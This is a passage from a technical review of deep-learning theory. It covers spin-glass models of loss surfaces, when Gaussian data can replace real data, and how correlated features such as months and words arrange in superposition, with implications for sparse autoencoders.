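where the $X$ are independent Gaussian numbers. This is the energy of a spherical spin glass, and mathematicians had already worked out the distribution of its critical points, where all the slopes are zero.

For large $\Lambda$, nearly all the local minima lie in a narrow band between the global minimum and $-2\Lambda\sqrt{(H-1)/H}$. For three layers ($H=3$), the top of the band is $-1.633\Lambda$ and the global minimum is about $-1.657\Lambda$, so nearly all the minima are within about 1.5 percent of the global minimum. Critical points above the band almost always have many downhill directions, so gradient descent can escape them. Choromanska and colleagues concluded that large networks rarely get stuck in a bad minimum. Finding the global minimum would take exponentially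 long, but they argued that it was not worth finding because it often leads to overfitting.

"The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks" compares the predictions of a spin-glass model with the behavior of networks trained on MNIST images reduced to 10 by 10 pixels. The experiment used 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, each trained from a different starting point. Test losses varied widely among small networks and much less among large ones, as in the paper's spin-glass simulations. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 to 0.41 as the networks grew, which supports the paper's claim that the lowest possible training loss is not worth pursuing.

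Choromanska and colleagues acknowledged that their assumptions might be unrealistic, and she set out the problem again in a 2015 paper with Yann LeCun and Gérard Ben Arous. They replied that real networks behaved like the model even though their paths are highly dependent. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) also calls some of the assumptions unrealistic, but notes that the predicted distribution of critical points appears in many practical applications. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) credits the original paper as one of the earliest to suggest that larger networks might have simpler loss surfaces.

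In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues objected to the "very strong assumptions on the network and its data" and extended the calculation beyond ReLU units. This removes a restriction on the network but keeps the assumptions about the data.

Those assumptions are the more serious problem because they make the labels drop out of the derivation. For the hinge loss, the simplified output is as likely to be positive as negative, so multiplying it by a label changes nothing. For the absolute loss, the label becomes part of a constant. The model therefore has the same loss surface whether the labels are true or random. In Bae and Jeong's networks, however, random labels changed the geometry around the solutions.

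The prediction about the global minimum also fits large networks badly. Zhang and colleagues' networks reached zero or near-zero training error even with random labels. The narrowing of the test losses is only weak evidence for the spin-glass model, because spare capacity could also give large networks similar losses. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work no longer tries to derive spin glasses from networks and instead uses them as a simple setting for studying gradient descent in many dimensions.

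### How to decide whether Gaussian data will do

The answer depends on the quantity of interest, the source of the labels and whether the model learns its own features.

| Quantity | Labels | Model | Can Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance replace the real data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum training loss | Coin flips | Linear, with a convex loss | Yes, if the groups in the data have similar covariances |
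| Squared training error without a penalty | Coin flips, or a linear rule plus noise | Linear | Yes, if the inputs span all dimensions |
| Squared test error | Linear rule plus noise | Linear | Usually, but not if some inputs are much larger than others |
| Classification error on new data | True classes | Linear | Not in general, and not on raw MNIST |
| Test error | Polynomial in a few directions | About $D^2$ random features | Only with squared losses, unless those directions keep their real distribution |
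| Shape of the loss around a solution | Any | Network that learns its features | No theorem covers this |

For a linear model with true labels, a histogram of each class's scores on new inputs is a quick check of whether Gaussian data can stand in for real data. If a class's histogram has two humps or a long tail on one side, a Gaussian calculation will probably get the classification error wrong. For a network that learns its features, the only reliable check is to train it on both kinds of data and compare the results.

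## Do learned features take a different arrangement when the data are correlated?

Researchers have trained the same small network on simplified data and on real text to see how it arranges its features when they outnumber its dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of the word "December" in a passage. Many researchers assume that a network represents each feature by a direction in the space of a layer's outputs, and adds up the directions of the features that are present. A layer with $m$ units has only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than $m$ features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the features it overlaps with also appear weakly active. The first detailed model of superposition assumed that features occur independently,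 a simplification comparable to replacing photographs with Gaussian vectors.

### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a network that compresses $n$ features into $m$ numbers and then tries to recover them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of adjustable constants called biases. The output for feature $i$ is

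$$x_i'=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2x_i+\sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j+b_i\Big),$$

where the sum is the interference. Training minimizes the squared errors $(x_i-x_i')^2$, each multiplied by the importance of its feature. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others.

The smallest example has two features and one dimension, so the network stores a single number $h$. It can keep one feature and drop the other, or it can point the features in opposite directions, so that $h=x_1-x_2$. Pointing them in opposite directions recovers the input exactly when only one feature is active, because the ReLU turns the other feature's negative output into zero. If both are active, with values 0.8 and 0.5, then $h=0.3$ and the outputs are 0.3 and 0. The network can also point both features in the same direction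 and output their average for each.

Suppose each feature is active with probability $p$. For independent features of equal importance, the average loss is $p^2/3$ with opposite directions and $p/3-p^2/4$ if the network drops one feature and guesses its average. Opposite directions are therefore better when $p$ is below $4/7$. The result changes if the two features are always active together, with unrelated values. At $p=0.05$ the losses are:

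| Layout | Independent features | Features always active together |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one feature | 0.0160 | 0.0160 |
| Opposite directions | 0.0008 | 0.0167 |
| Same direction | 0.0160 | 0.0042 |

The best layout for independent features is the worst one for features that occur together.

### Polygons and polytopes

With two dimensions and five independent features, the arrangement depends on how sparse the features are. When all features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the rest. At 80 percent sparsity, it stores four features as two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, all five form a pentagon.

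Neighboring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If the directions have length 1 and one feature is active with value 1, the outputs before the ReLU are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbors and $-0.81$ for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values. Raising the squared length of each direction to 1.45 and adding a bias of $-0.45$ also removes the neighbors' outputs and keeps the correct output at 1. But a feature with value 0.5 then produces an output of only 0.28. The trained networks had slightly negative biases and slightly longer directions, a compromise between suppressing interference and reproducing smaller values accurately.

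Elhage and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that each feature receives:

$$D_i=\frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j(w_i\cdot w_j)^2}.$$

The sum includes feature $i$ itself. A feature in a pentagon gets $2/5$ of a dimension, and one in an opposite pair gets $1/2$. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at a few such fractions, which corresponded to opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes (polytopes). Different shapes occupied perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interfered only with the few others in its own shape.

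In experiments with small groups of correlated features, the networks gave features that occur together perpendicular directions where possible, and otherwise put them side by side. With even less room, they merged the features into their average, as in the table. Features that never occur together ended up in opposite directions. However, the values within each group were unrelated, so each group varied in as many directions as it had features. In text, thousands of words vary together in far fewer directions than there are words.

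### Why interference can help

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used the same network to compress text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out function words such as prepositions. Each example covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and its input has a 1 for every word that appears and a 0 for every word that does not. The training set has 1.6 million examples. The true features are the words themselves, so they are known, and they are correlated as they are in real text.

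Before turning to text, they tested 12 artificial features arranged in a circle like the months of a year. They generated each example by picking a point on the circle, adding some noise, and switching each month on with a probability that increases the closer it is to that point. Neighboring months therefore tend to appear together, and opposite months rarely do.

An idealized version shows what the network can gain from this. Suppose that month $k$ deviates from its average by exactly $\cos(\theta-30^\circ k)$, where $\theta$ is the time of year. All 12 values then depend on just two numbers, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. A linear network with two dimensions can recover them perfectly by placing the months in order around a circle, with

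$$w_i\cdot w_j=\tfrac16\cos\big(30^\circ(i-j)\big).$$

Each month contributes only a sixth of the correct value to its own output, and interference from the other 11 months supplies the remaining five sixths.

Prieto and colleagues show that this holds in general for a linear network if the data vary in at most $m$ directions. At the best solution, the interference on feature $i$ equals $(1-\|w_i\|^2)$ times the feature's own value, and the squared weights add up to $m$. If a ReLU filters out the interference instead, every feature needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. For the months, the sum is 2 in the first case and about 12 in the second. Weight decay penalizes this sum, so it favors the shared arrangement.

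The trained ReLU networks used both methods. With fewer than 6 dimensions, they placed the 12 months in a circle. With 6 to 10 dimensions, they arranged the months in opposite pairs, as they would for independent features. With 12 dimensions, they gave each month its own perpendicular direction.

### What the network does with text

On text, words with related meanings formed clusters when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay. The months formed a circle in the two directions along which their weights varied most, and seasonal words lay close to the months they occur with. A decoder without a ReLU recovered 98 percent of the variance of the month features, although no month was perpendicular to all the others.

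The network uses both methods for the word "Christmas". When it is the only word in the input, the network outputs about 0.2 for it instead of 1. In 81 percent of the test passages that contain "Christmas", interference from other words, such as "December", improved the output. A passage that lists all the months does not produce a false "Christmas", because the contributions from months on opposite sides of the circle almost cancel. If a passage about the season leaves out "Christmas", the ReLU and a negative bias keep the output low.

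Filtering was more common by number of words. Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if a decoder reproduced at least half of its variance. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. The threshold is loose and frequent words receive more room, so this count does not measure how much each method contributes to the accuracy of a typical word.

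Clusters and circles also appeared with a second text collection and in a two-layer Transformer trained to list the words seen so far. Remembering which words occurred together still helps with that task, so the task is closer to the original experiment than ordinary language modeling is. Even words that the network reconstructed poorly fell into sensible clusters, so a meaningful arrangement doesn't guarantee that the network represents each word accurately.

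*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle of months mathematically for word embeddings, lists of numbers that a simple model learns for each word from how often pairs of words occur together. If the tendency of two months to occur together depends only on the time between them, the embeddings' main directions of variation are sines and cosines of the time of year. The predicted shapes matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models. The circle remained after the researchers deleted all the statistics on months occurring together, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other symmetries, including those of musical chords.

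Circles can also form without correlations between the numbers in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, using each pair of numbers only once so that no pair was more common than another. The network's representations of the numbers still formed circles, because it used their sines and cosines to do the addition. Accuracy was 94 percent when the researchers kept only the directions that represented the sines and cosines, and 3 percent when they removed only those directions. A circle in a trained network could therefore reflect either the statistics of the data or a calculation that the network performs.

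### When some features are more frequent than others

Words also differ enormously in frequency. Elhage and colleagues made one feature in a pentagon rarer than the other four. At first, the other four moved toward the rare feature, deforming the pentagon. When that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network dropped it and the other four abruptly formed two opposite pairs.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how feature frequency affects the loss as a network's width $m$ grows. They kept the features independent, let the $i$-th most frequent one occur with a probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, and used weight decay to control superposition. With strong weight decay, the network represented only the most frequent features, and the loss came from the ones it dropped. For $\alpha>1$, this loss shrinks like $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$.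 With negative weight decay, which pushes every direction toward length 1, the network represented all the features, and the loss came from interference between them. The squared overlap between many directions spread through $m$ dimensions is about $1/m$, so the loss fell like $1/m$ for a wide range of frequency distributions. At $\alpha=1.5$, doubling the width halves the loss when the network represents all the features, but reduces it by only about 30 percent when the network drops the rarer ones.

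The loss falls faster with width $m$ when a few features are much more frequent than the rest. Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of roughly the larger of 1 and $2(\alpha-1)$, but did not prove this rule. They also examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights, treating each token as a feature. The overlaps between tokens' output directions shrank roughly like $1/m$, and the part of the loss that depends on width fell like $m^{-0.91}$. This supports the toy model, but other parts of a language model also improve with size, so the exponent alone is not enough to show that superposition is the cause.

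In this model weight decay reduces superposition, whereas Prieto and colleagues found that it encourages correlated words to share directions. Both findings can hold because weight decay limits the total length of the feature directions, so the network cannot give every feature its own direction of length 1. When features are independent, the network can only save weight by dropping some of them, but when they are correlated, it can use short, overlapping directions and let the features help to reconstruct one another.

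Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, found that width alone can decide whether the network drops features. Even when all features were equally frequent, narrow networks split them into a group with directions of similar length and a group with almost none. Dropping a feature costs a fixed amount, while the interference from keeping it grows with the number of active features and shrinks with width. All $n$ features fit once the width passes a threshold that grows like

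$$m^*\sim\bar E\,\ln\frac{n}{\bar E},$$

where $\bar E$ is the average number of active features per input. For 10,000 features with 50 active, the expression gives about 265, to be multiplied by a constant that depends on how much the features' values vary. Below the threshold, the loss is proportional to $\bar E$ and depends only weakly on width. Far above it, the loss grows roughly with the square of $\bar E$ and falls like $1/m$.

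Unequal frequencies raised the threshold, because the network represents the rarest features last, but they lowered the loss. More frequent features received a larger share of the dimensions and had less interference. Guo and colleagues tested only moderate differences in frequency. They also considered correlations only in a form where all features are interchangeable. That rules out arranging the months in a circle, because January would have to be as close to July as to February.

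### What remains of the independent-feature model

Some predictions of the independent-feature model hold for correlated data too. Networks still store more features than they have dimensions, the ReLU still filters out harmful interference, and opposite pairs still appear when there is enough room. The $1/m$ trend in language models also matches a calculation that ignores correlations.

The polytopes depend more on the simplified data. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features and found that the shares $D_i$ added up to nearly the number of dimensions. They prove that if the sum equals that number exactly, the features divide into groups in perpendicular subspaces and spread evenly within each one. Polygons, tetrahedra and the other shapes are examples of such groups. But they have confirmed that the sum comes close to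 the number of dimensions only in toy networks.

### What this means for reading features out of networks

Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Ivanov and colleagues argue that this list leaves out how the features relate to one another. They distinguish overlap between directions that only saves space, such as between two unrelated topics, from overlap that reflects a real relationship, such as between the days of the week. In their example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in one plane, while "heads" and "tails" lie on a line perpendicular to it. A sparse autoencoder would return five separate directions without showing which belong together.

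Correlations can also make a sparse autoencoder's list of features wrong. The researcher chooses how many features the autoencoder may use for each input. According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), if this number is too low, the autoencoder mixes correlated features together, even if their true directions are perpendicular. Experiments with overlapping directions gave the same pattern with more noise.

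Circular arrangements of features had led some researchers to doubt that each feature corresponds to a single direction. Prieto and colleagues argue that a circle alone is not evidence against this, because compressing ordinary one-direction features can produce one. The sines and cosines in the addition task may be an exception, because doubling a cosine gives the cosine of a different angle, or a value no cosine can have, instead of a stronger version of the same feature. Prieto and colleagues suggest testing sparse autoencoders on their compressed text, since its true features and their arrangement are known.
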